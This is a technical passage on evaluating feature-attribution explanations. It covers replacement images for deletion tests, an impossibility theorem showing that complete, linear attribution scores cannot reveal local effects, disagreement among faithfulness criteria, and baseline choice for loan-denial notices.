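Their remedy is to search for an image that means nothing to the particular network. If $h(\tilde x)$ is the list of activations just before the last layer, they look for the image $\tilde x$ that minimises

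$$\lVert h(\tilde x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

To keep the result somewhat like a photograph, the search fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjusts only how the frequencies line up. If the search succeeds, only the last layer's constant terms contribute to the output. The replacement can't restore the snow because it doesn't depend on the photograph.

Searching for a replacement image removed information more efficiently than the existing schemes and kept the pictures closer to the training data. Some of this improvement is automatic, since the search directly minimises activations that both measurements rely on. The improvement also doesn't show whether the test now ranks saliency methods correctly. The search may not find the best image, and Picard and colleagues found that the image varies greatly between networks. A comparison between two retrained networks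 would therefore use two different replacements, and differences in their deletion scores could come from the replacements as well as the maps.

Until there is a better solution, it seems safest to run the deletion test with several replacements that make sense for the task and report all the results. It is useful evidence for a method if it scores best under every replacement, but if the best-scoring method changes with the replacement, the test doesn't support a general ranking.

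### What complete scores can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that when IG, SHAP or a similar method gives income a positive score, inferring that a higher income would raise the output can be no better than guessing. People often make this inference.

Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

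- The feature can take any value in a range around the input, and at least some of the references lie outside the range that the question is about.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, so that whatever it does near the input, it could continue in almost any way further off. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

An example with one feature shows why the inference fails. Suppose the input is 1, the reference is 0, and we want to know whether the output rises or falls between 0.9 and 1.1. Model A's output rises over that range and model B's falls, but both models return 1 at the input. By completeness, the feature's score is $f(1)-f(0)$, so both models get a score of −2 if they return 3 at the reference, and 1 if they return 0 there. The score depends only on the outputs at the input and the reference, so it can't distinguish the rising model from the falling one.

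Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two kinds of behaviour near the input and any score. Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour. The test's sensitivity is its chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is its chance of reporting no such behaviour when it is absent, both for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

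$$\text{specificity}\ \le\ 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both. More samples or better agreement between runs can't help, because the theorem applies to exact scores.

This is a worst-case result, so by itself it doesn't show how often real maps are misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider simple models such as $f(x)=ax^2-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. At the input 1, the slope is $2a-1$. If the references −0.87 and 0.87 are used equally often, the score is about $0.24a-1$. Its sign is therefore wrong when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 4.1, which is the case for 31% of the models. With the single reference 0.87, the sign is wrong for only about 1%. As printed, their proposition gives an error rate of 25% to 50% for both cases, so it seems to be missing a condition on the average reference.

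They tested the inference on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten retrained networks for each. To find the true answer, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. In almost all the tests, SHAP and IG did about as well as guessing at identifying which direction raised the output and which features the output was sensitive to. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, so a map could mark the right region and still fail them.

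The theorem does not rule out every way of finding a feature's effect. All these methods identify the effect of each feature if the model is linear. The gradient gives the effect of a change small enough that the model is nearly linear across it. A user with a precisely specified question can also answer it by querying the model many times.

For example, we might ask whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can ever move the output by 0.01, when we know that the output never changes faster than the feature. If it can, the output must differ from its original value over at least 0.01 of the feature's range, which is a fifth of the 0.05 we are testing. Each value chosen at random from those we are testing then has at least a 20% chance of revealing the effect, and 11 values reveal it with a probability above 90%. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough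 for ten features together, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. This takes a lot of computation, but it answers the question directly.

### Matching the test to the claim

Faithfulness tests can disagree even when they use the same replacement value. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example with four features and an output of 20. Replacing a single feature with zero lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The paper scores three maps on three criteria. Infidelity is the average squared gap between a feature's score and the change in output when that feature alone is replaced. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the two highest-scored features are replaced together, and sufficiency is the drop when only those two are kept.

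| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 15 | 13 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 19 | 14 |

Each map is the best on one criterion. The first perfectly predicts the effect of replacing any single feature. But because the third and fourth features can substitute for each other, removing either one hardly changes the output, while removing both lowers it by 19. Only the third map ranks both of these features at the top.

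Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these criteria is the single correct measure of faithfulness, because the people who use a map have to decide what claim about the model to draw from it. The first three rows below are suggested by how they sort eight published criteria, and the last two follow from the tests above.

| Claim made with the map | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The scores predict how much the output changes | Replace features or groups and compare the changes with the scores (infidelity) |
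| The prediction depends on the highlighted features | Remove them (comprehensiveness, deletion) |
| The highlighted features are enough for the prediction | Keep only them (sufficiency, insertion) |
| The scores divide the difference from a reference | Check completeness, and check the reference after preparation |
| Raising this feature would raise the output | Change the feature and run the model |

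The purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice of baseline, as it does for loan denials. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by their Shapley values, with an approved applicant's profile as the baseline. Their example used a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the applicant was rejected instead of approved. One example method in the official guidance also compares the applicant with the averages of people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. A deletion test of such a notice should take its replacement values from a profile near the threshold.

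Knowing how an explanation will be used doesn't settle every question about it. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named reason. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

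Testing one correction at a time would find this problem, but it fails if either of two faults is enough to trigger the same penalty. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the test would detect neither fault. A lender whose notices are meant to help applicants find errors should therefore test single corrections first, then pairs.
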